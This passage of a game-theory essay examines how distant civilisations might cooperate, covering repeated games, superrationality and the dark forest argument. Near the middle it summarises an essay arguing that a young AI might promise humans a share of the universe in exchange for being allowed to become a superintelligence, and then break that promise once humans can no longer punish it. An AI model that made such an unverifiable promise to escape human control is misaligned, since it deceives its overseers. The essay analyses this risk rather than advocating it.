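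Rasmusen proves more generally that, if the players are patient enough, any finite sequence of moves can be part of an equilibrium in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one such equilibrium, both players follow the sequence and then cooperate for ever, but if either departs from the sequence, both defect from then on. Lasting cooperation could therefore follow a period in which A repeatedly exploits B, and a period of perfect cooperation could end in something much worse. To predict B's conduct from its record, A needs some other reason to think that B follows a simple rule.

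Experts disagree about which strategies human players use in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even with data from many games. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of players in one experimental treatment used tit for tat. Yves Breitmoser estimated from the same treatment that 90 per cent used semi-grim, a strategy in which the probability of cooperating depends on the last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reject his interpretation and find that a few simple fixed rules, chiefly always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat, account for most play. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player. One type mostly defects. The other two, cautious and strong cooperators, both use semi-grim but differ in how often they cooperate in the first round.

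*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people tried to identify strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, they tended to infer a punishing one. This bias may help cooperation, because an observer who expects another player to punish cheating has a reason not to cheat. There is no evidence that other civilisations would share this bias.

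### Patient deceivers and final moves

A dishonest civilisation can deliberately build a good record. Tranquilizer, an entry in Axelrod's second tournament, usually cooperated for the first one or two dozen moves and then began to defect occasionally. It came only twenty-seventh, because many opponents retaliated at once. A civilisation whose victim could not respond for centuries would have more to gain from the same strategy.

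A good record is stronger evidence of reliability if a deceiver would probably have acted by now. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be reliable or to be a deceiver that will defect at a random time in the next 1,000 years. After 500 years of good conduct, A should put the chance that B is reliable at two thirds, because half of the possible deceivers would already have defected. If every deceiver would wait for an opportunity that has not yet arisen, the chance remains one half. B also gives up little to build the record, since it gets 3 a year from mutual cooperation and only 1 from mutual defection.

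The calculations so far also depend on both players surviving. Axelrod assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. He warns that trying to ruin a rival removes the prospect of future dealings that sustains cooperation, and gives Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as an example. American economic sanctions were weakening Japan, and its leaders chose to attack before it became even weaker.

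If B could destroy A with a single strike, patience might even make B more dangerous, because a patient civilisation values a permanent gain more. A thousand years of honest trade would show A how B behaves when A can still respond, but not what B would do if it could destroy A safely.

### History carried by light

Light from B's planet might provide a longer record of B's conduct than A and B's own dealings. It carries information about what is happening there, and B cannot take it back. A distant observer could watch B for thousands of years before making contact and judge its conduct from that history.

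However, light from any given year passes A only once. If A starts watching B in year 500 from 100 light years away, it first sees B as it was in year 400 and then sees later events. Light from before year 400 has already passed A. A more distant observer could record that light when it arrived and send the information to A, but A would have to trust the observer's account.

Seeing detail is also difficult. To distinguish features a kilometre across at 100 light years, a visible-light telescope would need to be about 580,000 kilometres wide, one and a half times the distance from Earth to the Moon. Even then, an image of a destroyed city might not reveal who attacked it or why. Broadcasts could reveal more about motives, but a civilisation that expects an audience can choose what to broadcast.

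The visible history may also show the wrong kind of conduct. Keith Cooper points out that a civilisation could be peaceful internally but hostile to life on other planets, or that a dictatorship could be enforcing the peace. The most relevant evidence would be how B had treated other civilisations, but B may never have met one.

In year 500, A also sees B only as it was in year 400, and anything A sends then will not reach B until year 600. A must therefore predict how B will act 200 years after the latest conduct it can see. If B's rule has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

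A long history would help A estimate how stable B's rule is. Suppose A assumes that the annual chance of change is constant and initially considers every value equally likely. After n years without a change, the chance for A of another m years without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. The chance of another 200 unchanged years is about one half after 200 such years, and about 98 per cent after 10,000. A steady record many times longer than 2L would therefore be good evidence that an honest civilisation's rule is stable, though the formula doesn't apply to a deceiver waiting for the right moment.

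Visible conduct could be most useful if other civilisations are willing to act on it. Suppose A and B are 100 light years apart and a third civilisation, C, is 10 light years from A. If A cheats B, C can see this after 10 years and its response can reach A after 20, compared with 200 years for B's. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, a loss 20 years away counts for 0.82 of the same loss now, so the threat of losing C as a partner could deter A even though B is too far away to do so. C could also respond if A destroyed B.

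But C would need to know why A stopped cooperating. A might be cheating B, or punishing B for something B did earlier. Light showing what B did would reach C no later than light showing A's response, so C could tell the difference if it had been watching both closely enough. If it had been watching only A, it would probably have missed the evidence about B. C could then ask B, but the answer would take between 180 and 220 years, which would remove much of the advantage of having a nearby observer. If C acted without an answer, it might punish A for retaliating.

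## Cooperating without messages

A and B may be too far apart for messages to be useful, since a message and its reply take about 200,000 years to cross the galaxy and return. They may also have to decide how they would treat each other before either knows that the other exists. A could still consider what it would do in B's place and treat the answer as evidence of what B would do.

### Superrationality

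In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes trying this idea on 20 friends in 1983. He wrote to each of them, asking them to choose once between cooperating and defecting, without consulting anyone. Each choice counted as a move against each of the other 19 people, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each person would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

He hoped they would reason as follows. All 20 face the same problem with the same information, and each will decide by reasoning alone. A valid argument convinces everyone who understands it, so all 20 will choose alike. They will therefore either all get $57 or all get $19, and $57 is better.

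People can cooperate without messages even if neither person's choice influences the other's. Hofstadter compares them to two schoolchildren in different states who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39. A child who first gets 49 and then corrects it to 39 will expect the other child to have written 39 too, but the correction doesn't change what the other child wrote.

Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. Few of his friends were superrational. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Even some of the cooperators did not reason this way. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector.

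Similarity can also spread doubt. In a game suggested by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, 20 people can each push a button for a guaranteed $100. Those who refrain get $1,000 if nobody pushes and nothing if anybody does. Refraining pays more on average only if the chance that all 19 others refrain is above 10 per cent. If they decide independently, that requires each to be about 89 per cent likely to refrain. But a player who hesitates and thinks the others are similar must assume they are hesitating too, which is a reason to hesitate more. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt, and it threatens cooperation even in an assurance game, where nobody gains by exploiting others.

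Players who reason alike also have trouble taking different roles. Hofstadter imagines a prize of a billion dollars for whichever of 20 people replies to a letter, if only one does. His solution is for each person to reply with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance of exactly one reply. If two civilisations wanted the same empty star system, each would do best to go there with probability one half, but they would still clash or leave it empty half the time.

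### The causal decision theorist's reply

One of Hofstadter's friends, Sidney Nagel, defected because his choice would not affect anybody else's. Philosophers had already debated this point through Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers someone an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, but people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million.

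Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other does not take theirs. The other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

Under evidential decision theory, A considers what its choice would indicate about B. Let x be the chance that B cooperates if A does, and y the chance that B cooperates if A defects. A should cooperate when 3x, its average payoff from cooperating, is greater than 1 + 4y, its average payoff from defecting. If x is 0.9, for example, A should cooperate only if y is below 0.425.

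Under causal decision theory, A considers only what its choice would bring about. A's choice cannot affect B's, so A must use the same chance of B cooperating in both calculations, and defecting always comes out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* summarises the principle as aiming for good outcomes instead of evidence of good outcomes. Lewis held this view and would defect however alike the two prisoners were, even if he were certain that they would choose alike.

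On the evidential view, how similar the two sides must be for cooperation to be rational depends on the payoffs. In Lewis's version, a prisoner who cooperates gives up only a thousandth of what the other gains, so it is enough for their choices to match just over 50.05 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 71 per cent. Superrational cooperation is therefore easiest when each side can help the other greatly while giving up little.

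Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* cites a survey on Newcomb's problem in which about 30 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 20 per cent favoured taking one. A civilisation that accepted superrationality could not assume that others did. If A thinks there is a chance p that B reasons exactly as A does, and that otherwise B will defect, A should cooperate only if p exceeds one third. This is the same threshold as for trusting B's promise when A moves first.

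### Strangers who reason alike

Oesterheld extends the argument to civilisations that will never meet. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason about such problems much as we do but want different things. Some may care most about reducing suffering, and others about art. If each helps the other's cause whenever it can do so with little loss to its own, both do better than if each pursues only its own. Neither can observe or reward the other, so each must treat its own decision to help as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping too.

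The online post *Babyeater's dilemma* gives an example with ten isolated worlds, each with its own values. Every world cares about what happens on all ten. A world's own best plan is worth 10 by its own values and 1 by each of the others'. A compromise plan is worth 3 by everyone's values. Each world therefore scores 10 + 9 = 19 if all ten follow their own best plans, and 10 × 3 = 30 if all ten compromise.

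A world that compromises loses 7 at home but gains 2 for every other world that compromises along with it and would otherwise have been selfish. On evidential reasoning, compromising is therefore worthwhile only if at least four of the other nine worlds would decide the same way. One commenter on the post doubted that human and alien reasoning would be that similar, because a small difference in a complicated line of thought can reverse its conclusion.

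Oesterheld argues that even weak similarity between agents can matter if there are enough of them. If one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that each of a billion others is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. This doesn't help when A and B are dealing only with each other, because if A's cooperation makes B's only one percentage point more likely, A gives up far more than it can expect in return.

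Researchers have tried to define how similar agents must be to cooperate without messages. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, proposes an equilibrium in which an agent considering a change of strategy treats this as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the agents are not similar at all. Exact copies must play the strategy that is best for them when they all play it.

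To apply this idea to the payoffs used here, suppose both sides plan to cooperate and A considers cooperating only with probability q. Let b be the chance that B would make the same change. If B does, A averages 1 + 3q − q². If B keeps cooperating, A averages 5 − 2q. A's overall average is

b(1 + 3q − q²) + (1 − b)(5 − 2q).

A has no reason to lower q from 1 if this average is not falling as q reaches 1. Its slope at q = 1 is 3b − 2, so mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least two thirds. A similar calculation shows that mutual defection is stable only when b is at most one quarter, so enough similarity rules it out. In the earlier results for visible rules, mutual defection was always stable.

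The agents would not need to know each other's full rules. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents who see only a single number measuring how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents who can read each other's code. But someone has to compare the agents to produce that number, and two civilisations without contact have no one to do it.

Differences between the two sides create a further problem even when both accept superrationality. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, notes that agents who are not identical can disagree about who should get most of the gains, so they have to negotiate a shared decision. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) therefore treats distant cooperation as a bargaining problem in which each side is unsure of the others' values. Each must guess what the others want and which compromise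 they would consider fair.

### Prediction without commitment

Superrational agents cooperate without announcing anything or giving up any options. Agent A cooperates because it predicts that agent B will reach the same conclusion, but A can still decide to defect at any time before it acts. The only thing discouraging this is that if A finds a good reason to defect, B has probably found it too.

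This also distinguishes superrationality from cooperation between programs that simulate each other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that an agent's defection in a simulation may be visible to its opponent, which gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate. Superrational cooperation lacks this reason, so it generally depends on rejecting causal decision theory.

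Better information about the other players can remove the reason to cooperate that comes from treating one's own choice as evidence about theirs. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's game who is about to post a card saying "cooperate". A postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells the player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is no longer much evidence about theirs, so defecting is better. The same would be true if the postal worker had predicted that everyone would cooperate. Similarly, if civilisation A had watched civilisation B long enough to predict its choice almost perfectly, A could no longer treat its own choice as useful evidence about B's.

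One solution is for A to decide, before it learns anything about B, to cooperate whatever it learns. Oesterheld calls a decision theory updateless if it always chooses the policy that looked best before new information arrived. A would then have to follow a fixed rule, even when what it learned made defection attractive.

### "The Demiurge's Older Brother"

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* shows how much two minds must assume about each other to cooperate in this way. An artificial mind called 9-tsiak wakes more than two billion years ago. It concludes that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind and that an older one will eventually destroy it. It therefore simulates the older mind inside a sealed part of itself, threatens the simulation with weapons and demands terms of surrender.

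The simulated Older Brother answers that it is frightened too. It may really be the oldest mind in the universe, but it could not know this when it woke, and it too spent its first milliseconds planning its surrender. It describes two stars 1,000 light years apart whose civilisations are at about the same stage. An artificial mind that wakes at one star is either the first or in danger from a mind that woke at the other within the last thousand years, whose light has not yet arrived. Both would do well to adopt the same policy, under which whichever proves stronger protects the weaker one's values, or at least leaves it alone in its own system.

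The argument works only if each mind settles its policy before it knows which is stronger. In Glass's game, half of the available good was worth 3.43 and all of it 4.11. A mind with an even chance of being stronger would average about 2.06 if the stronger took everything, and 3.43 if they shared equally. But a mind that thought itself more than 83 per cent likely to be the stronger would prefer a policy of the stronger taking everything. 9-tsiak must assume that the other mind was about as uncertain as itself.

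It must also assume that the other values each additional star less than the last. A reader called aphyer pointed out that a mind without such diminishing returns would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of getting the whole universe to getting half of it for certain.

Then the two must arrive at the same terms. The Older Brother mentions both merging their values and dividing territory, and a mind that expected one arrangement might regard the other as a breach. Another reader, Luke Perrin, argued that fair terms would depend on technology. A weak mind that can wreck most of a strong one's systems might get half of everything, while one that can't damage anything might get nothing.

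Finally, each must believe that the other will keep the agreement after discovering that it is stronger. The stronger one would then gain nothing by keeping it, like Parfit's traveller once he has reached home. The Older Brother refers to that example and says it will act as an algorithm whose output also determines what happened earlier. It uses the same reasoning for its final demand, that 9-tsiak spare and hide from any living species that might one day build such a mind, and 9-tsiak agrees. In 2114, an artificial mind built by humans explains that humanity has never seen any aliens because they left Earth alone and hid, knowing that humans might one day build a mind like it.

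Several readers rejected this last step. One of them, Loquat, argued that a mind deciding what to do already exists and has no reason to care about cases in which it doesn't exist.

The agreement also involves only one mind. 9-tsiak builds the Older Brother from its own ideas about how such minds reason, then accepts terms from it. If the real older mind is a causal decision theorist, 9-tsiak has prepared to cooperate with something that will destroy it.

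### A parent civilisation and its colony

A civilisation that founds a colony can prepare for the separation before the colonists leave. This partly avoids the dispute about decision theory. Oesterheld points out that even a causal decision theorist who expected to play against its own copies would bind itself to cooperate before it was copied, because only then would its choice cause all of theirs.

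The parent could copy its leaders' minds and give the copies the matching posts in the colony. If minds are computations, and the same computation gives the same result everywhere, each copy will decide as the original would with the same information. But if the parent and colony are 50 light years apart, they will not have the same information, because news takes 50 years to travel between them. If each continually reported its news, they could coordinate by agreeing to base joint decisions in year 500 only on events up to year 450, which both would know about.

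Alternatively, the colony could choose its own leaders, and each side could keep simulations of the other's leaders to consult. The two governments could then differ, but they would have to agree beforehand on how much weight to give the simulated leaders' advice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the leaders would also need conditional rules like those of the programs that read each other.

A third method is to write the most important values and decision rules into a constitution that neither side can change. New leaders can learn it, so it outlasts the people who wrote it. But two governments that have been apart for centuries may interpret the same sentence differently.

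Change over time, or drift, threatens all three. A copied leader has different experiences from the original and may come to want different things. A simulation still represents the leader as they were, even if they have since changed their mind, lost power or died. Running a simulation several times can correct random mistakes. If each run is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of nine runs is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the real leader has changed, all nine runs will give the same outdated answer.

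Suppose that the leaders on each side have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of changing in a way that matters. Evidential reasoning supports cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the two sides' choices are at least 71 per cent likely to match. The chance that neither side has changed falls below that level after about 168 years. If changed leaders still agreed half the time by luck, the chance of a match would stay above that level for about 423 years.

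Regular updates replace this time limit with a distance limit. If each side constantly sends new simulations of its leaders, the latest one the other side has is always L years old. At the same rate of change, the chance that both sides' simulations are still accurate stays above 71 per cent up to about 168 light years, however long ago the colony left.

To coordinate reliably at any distance, civilisations therefore have to freeze the parts of themselves that make joint decisions. If they want those parts to keep changing, they have to stay close enough to exchange updates. Freezing only the leaders may not be enough, because citizens who continued to change would eventually find their rulers' values archaic or even monstrous. As a compromise, civilisations could fix a constitution that leaves room for change within it, and coordinate in more detail only with near neighbours.

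Both options also reduce resilience. Spreading to other stars protects a civilisation because a disaster at one is unlikely to reach the rest. But settlements that decide alike can all make the same fatal mistake, and an outsider that finds a weakness in one has found it in all of them.

Unity does have a benefit for outsiders. Suppose B helps a ship from a parent civilisation 100 light years away, and the parent has a colony 10 light years from B that honours the parent's debts. B can send the colony a digitally signed receipt and get a signal in return after 20 years instead of 200. This gives B a reason to help even if it is too impatient to wait for the parent.

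### Giving notice of a change

Civilisations that don't freeze their rules need a way to change them without surprising their partners. Suppose A and B are 50 light years apart and A announces a new rule in year 0. B hears of it in year 50. If the new rule takes effect in year 20, B will rely on the old one for 30 years after it stops applying. A must therefore give at least 50 years' notice, and more for some purposes.

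| What must happen before the new rule takes effect | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| B hears of the change | 50 years |
| B has ten years to prepare | 60 years |
| A receives B's reply | 100 years |
| All radio signals that B sent before hearing of the change reach A | 100 years |
| All ships that B launched at half the speed of light before hearing of the change reach A | 150 years |

A can avoid the longest delays by applying the old rule to anything B sent before year 50.

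More notice is not always better, because both sides can stop at the same time only if the notice period equals the light delay. Suppose A, 50 light-years from B, announces in year 0 that it will stop sending B useful knowledge. With 50 years' notice, B hears in year 50 and both can stop that year. With 80 years' notice, B can stop in year 50 while A continues until year 80, since A will not see that B has stopped until year 100. With no notice, A stops in year 0 and B continues until year 50.

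Giving notice also makes it hard to respond to emergencies, because A has to keep an unsuitable rule for 50 years. A could reduce this problem by including exceptions in the original rule. If B already knows how A will respond to a particular danger, A can act at once without breaking its word, although B will not learn for 50 years that the exception applies.

Gradual drift is harder to announce than a deliberate change, because a government whose values shift a little each decade may never notice a point when it should warn anyone.

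### Whether successors are bound

If A announces a change with 50 years' notice, its government in year 30 must still be willing to wait another 20. The people who made the promise may be dead by then, and their successors may see no reason to keep it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let institutions bind their successors for far longer than any human institution has managed. They think AGI could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values, and that institutions built on it could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. That is much longer than a signal takes to cross the galaxy, so such an institution could keep a promise to any civilisation in the galaxy.

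The claim is about technical feasibility. A civilisation would still have to decide to build such an institution and give it enough power to stop later generations from replacing it. The institution would also preserve any mistakes its founders made.

The essay *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much less hopeful about promises made before one side matures. It considers a young AI that offers humans a share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. By then, humans can no longer punish it, and it probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. The young AI might make the offer sincerely and still be unable to make its later self honour it. The essay cautiously compares this to adults who don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

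On this account, human honour evolved because people dealt with the same partners repeatedly, and it has often failed when one side became much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist them, although they kept some others.

The essay leaves open the possibility that a promise could bind a successor. But even if the young AI could commit itself, humans could not tell whether it had. The essay compares this to buying a used car priced at $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is above 80 per cent, and a salesman's promise does not raise that chance if dishonest salesmen promise the same thing. If humans could foresee how the mature AI would decide, and would refuse to release one that would break its word, the AI could grow up only if it were disposed to keep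 its promise.

To rely on a promise from B, A has to predict B's successors as well as its present government. A young civilisation may not understand its own future well enough to describe it accurately. An institution of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe could make B's successors more predictable, but A would still need evidence that B had built it and that nobody could dismantle it.

A parent civilisation is better placed, because it can inspect its colony's institutions before the ships leave, but it may still misjudge how those institutions will develop. A colony that grows far more capable than its parent may come to see its constitution as a promise that others made on its behalf before it could decide for itself.

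## Suspicion, first strikes and deterrence in science fiction

A civilisation that cannot predict what its neighbour will become may want to destroy it while it is still weak. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the sociologist Luo Ji concludes that every rational civilisation will think this way. Humanity is awaiting an invasion fleet from Trisolaris, a planet about four light years away, whose inhabitants learned of Earth when the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sent a message into space.

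### The dark forest argument

Luo Ji builds his argument from two axioms and two further ideas that he gets from Ye. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, explains all four.

1. Survival is a civilisation's primary need.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the total matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Two civilisations can never be sure of each other. Even if both are peaceful, A does not know whether B thinks A is peaceful, or what B thinks A believes about B. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
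4. A civilisation's technology can advance very suddenly, so a weak neighbour may soon be a dangerous one. Liu calls this a technological explosion.

Luo Ji concludes that a civilisation should stay hidden and destroy any other it finds. He compares the universe to a dark forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter who shoots whatever he meets. To test the idea, he broadcasts the position of a distant star and goes into hibernation for about two centuries. When he wakes, humanity learns that somebody has destroyed the star.

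A stranger might leave the work and risk of such an attack to someone else. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) models this as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everybody benefits if at least one player acts but each would rather it were another. If a strike costs c and removing the danger is worth v to each player, the chance that somebody strikes approaches 1 − c/v as the number of players grows. If c is a hundredth of v, the chance approaches 99 per cent. This assumes that every player regards the exposed star as a danger worth removing.

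According to Liu's argument, civilisations should both hide and attack, but hiding and attacking need separate defences. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, points out that earlier writers such as David Brin imagined civilisations hiding from one or a few killers. Liu's argument, however, implies that it is rational for every civilisation to be a killer.

### Greed or fear

Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, reconstructed the argument as a game and checked the proofs by computer. The two axioms alone do not lead to Luo Ji's conclusion. Civilisations that put survival first and share finite matter can still live in peace if they can verify intentions, enforce agreements, defend themselves easily or communicate quickly, so the rest of the argument has to rule out all four conditions.

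Suppose A and B have found each other. A strike destroys its target with probability q. If it fails, the target strikes back, and this strike also succeeds with probability q. Let r be the chance, in A's view, that B will strike. If A waits, it dies with probability rq. If A strikes first, it dies with probability (1 − q)q. When the cost of a strike is negligible compared with extinction, A should strike if

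r > 1 − q.

For example, if strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, A should strike only if it thinks B is more than 30 per cent likely to strike.

The dark forest is an assurance game, as Ou concludes, because attacking a peaceful B only exposes A to a return strike. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, A would gain by striking even if it knew that B was peaceful.

Finite matter could turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma if A wanted B's planets enough to attack a neighbour it knew to be peaceful. But under the first premise, a civilisation puts survival above everything, so it would not risk extinction to get more matter. Greed could therefore motivate A only if it were sure its strike would succeed. Ou's formal model does not use the premise of finite matter.

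The chain of suspicion is also weaker than Luo Ji supposes. Suppose 10 per cent of civilisations are hostile and would strike in any case. A peaceful B might strike because it fears A, which gives A more reason to fear B, and so on. If the share of peaceful civilisations willing to strike always equalled the estimated danger, A's estimate would rise from 10 per cent to 19, then to 27, and approach certainty. But if strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, no peaceful civilisation has reason to strike until the danger exceeds 30 per cent. If everyone knows this, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. An earlier version of Ou's essay claimed that the chain always leads to certainty, and a revision in September 2026 corrected this.

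A technological explosion can raise the danger above the threshold. Suppose a peaceful neighbour has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a deadly threat before A can check on it again. The total danger is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or 32.5 per cent, and every civilisation should strike. This calculation assumes that a neighbour able to destroy A will want to. Ou acknowledges that this assumption is an interpretation of Liu's premise and does not follow from it.

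### The Hobbesian trap and unseen neighbours

When the danger stays below the threshold, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Game theorists call an action risk-dominant if it is the better reply to a player who is equally likely to choose either action. If 10 per cent of civilisations are hostile and the others are equally likely to strike or wait, there is a 55 per cent chance that B strikes. A should then strike first whenever strikes succeed more than 45 per cent of the time. Ou proves that if each side has a slightly different estimate of how well strikes work, both will choose the risk-dominant action, although both would prefer peace.

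Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis reach a similar result by applying a two-player model of the Cold War to first contact. In their model, war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, though they say it may be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. According to a reply reported in Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*, the two sides are driven to war only because both are so averse to risk.

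The trap also depends on A having no better guess about B than even odds. If A had good reason to believe that B's rule was never to strike first, A could safely wait.

Jebari and Asker's *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024) offers another reason to expect restraint. If humans found one civilisation nearby, they should infer that many others exist unseen. Since none of these has destroyed humanity or its neighbour, something probably prevents such attacks. If both sides reason this way, neither needs to strike.

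Humanity's own survival is weak evidence for this, because a destroyed civilisation could not consider the question. The neighbour's survival is better evidence. But Jebari and Asker leave open what prevents the attacks, and the implications depend on the mechanism. If unseen observers punish aggressors, A should not attack. If attacks are very difficult, A has little to fear from B, but a civilisation that found an easier method might not be restrained.

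### Objections to the premises

Civilisations may not all put survival first. Ou notes that some might accept a little danger for knowledge or moral principles. In Andrews's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, the astrophysicist Moiya McTier doubts that they would all reach the same fearful conclusion, since cultures on Earth don't. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone will attack, but a weaker argument that revealing oneself is safe, because a single hostile civilisation could be enough to make it dangerous.

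The finite supply of matter does not make neighbouring civilisations rivals in the near future. Korhonen argues that a civilisation able to live aboard starships for centuries could meet most of its needs by recycling, and would find asteroids and gas giants more useful than inhabited planets. Trade could benefit both sides even if one were far more advanced.

Growth will also run into another limit first, the speed of light. A civilisation that started with one star and increased its needs by 1 per cent a year would require 100 billion stars after about 2,500 years. By then its ships could have travelled at most 2,500 light years, a small fraction of the width of the galaxy, so it would have to slow its growth whether or not it had neighbours.

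Sudden technological growth makes attacks riskier as well as more tempting. If B is 100 light years away, A sees it as it was 100 years ago, and A's weapon would take at least another 100 years to arrive, so B has at least 200 years to develop beyond what A can see. By then B might have defences, colonies or better weapons than A's, any of which would lower q and so raise the level of fear at which striking makes sense.

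B may be stronger than it looks. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern seaside resort and decides that nothing there could threaten his war galleon. An advanced civilisation might also create a weak-looking decoy to draw out aggressors.

The argument also needs a premise that Liu does not list, that the forest is dark and civilisations are hard to find. Smith points out that space is mostly transparent, so advanced civilisations could examine every star with powerful telescopes or send probes. If they wanted to destroy everyone, they would not have to wait for a broadcast. It is also unclear who would attack if every civilisation keeps its power hidden for fear of being seen.

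Hiding is still easier to justify than attacking. Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of discovery by one percentage point, and discovery raises the chance of extinction by five points. Broadcasting then adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction. By Ou's formula, a civilisation should stay silent if survival is worth more than 2,000 times the benefits of contact and the burden of hiding combined. But silence does not help a civilisation that others would find with telescopes anyway.

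Others can also see an attack. A case for striking that considers only the neighbour is no longer reliable when the chance of an unseen party acting is above a limit given by Dam. This limit falls as a civilisation looks further ahead. Against a known aggressor, it is about 40 per cent for a civilisation looking six steps ahead and 4 per cent for one looking 200 steps ahead.

Unseen parties can also make striking the better choice. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak hunter, which attacks at once. A stronger hunter that had also found the striker then looks for other prey, because its target may already be dead. The striker survives for an expected 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

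Ou's simulations suggest when first strikes would spread among civilisations. In the first simulation, 100 civilisations inherited tendencies to broadcast or hide and to strike or wait. When 10 per cent were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time, nearly all came to hide, but almost none of the non-hostile ones struck first. Most victims had never noticed their attackers, so destroying them rarely removed a threat, and each attack risked retaliation and exposure.

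In the second simulation, civilisations grew at different speeds and reasoned about whether to strike. Non-hostile civilisations attacked 68 per cent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times weaker, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were stronger. They attacked about as often when no hostile civilisations existed. When Ou made attackers lose 100 times as much by striking, the share of all discoveries that led to an attack fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. Luo Ji's forest therefore appeared where strong civilisations could destroy weak ones before they grew and lose little by doing so, and the civilisations with most to fear from a neighbour's growth could also attack it most safely.

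### The council in *Children of Time*

In Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Children of Time* (2015), a council makes this decision on behalf of the last humans. They need a home, and their ship, the Gilgamesh, is approaching a planet inhabited by intelligent spiders. The humans are not sure who or what controls the planet. They have received what may be a welcome, but the planet's guardian drove them away on an earlier visit.

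Camp of the Children's *Sentient Spiders and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) quotes a speech in which the scientist Vitas compares the humans' situation to that of two prisoners who must each spare or accuse the other. She says that if the humans approach in peace and are wrong, the human race will probably die. If they attack and are wrong, they will lose a precious chance to reach an agreement. She concludes that attacking is the only rational choice, and the humans do so.

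Vitas tells the story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the situation she describes is an assurance game, because she would regret attacking a peaceful planet. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would be glad to have exploited it. Vitas's decision therefore depends on how likely the planet is to be hostile.

Suppose the humans lose 1,000 units if they wrongly trust the planet and 1 unit if they attack it needlessly. If h is the probability that the planet is hostile, they lose 1,000h on average by trusting it and 1 − h by attacking. Attacking is better once h exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so almost any doubt would justify war.

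This assumes that the attack always succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability s, and that if it fails, the planet's defenders destroy the ship even if they were peaceful before. Attacking then loses 1,000(1 − s) + s(1 − h), and is better than trust only when

h > (1,000 − 999s)/(1,000 + s).

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Chance of hostility needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
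| 99% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |

For an attack to be worthwhile, the chance that the planet is hostile must be at least about as high as the chance that the attack will fail, as in Ou's model. The enormous loss from misplaced trust hardly affects this threshold, because a failed attack brings the same loss. Vitas considers what happens if the humans misjudge the planet's intentions, but not if they misjudge its strength.

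Her calculation also includes only two options, but the humans could have tried to learn more before deciding, or approached in a way that put fewer of them at risk, although their failing ship limited how long they could wait.

The attack fails. The spiders fight their way aboard and infect the humans with a modified form of the virus that made the spiders intelligent. The modified virus makes its carriers recognise one another as kin. The fighting stops, the humans settle on the planet, and a mixed crew later sets out for another star.

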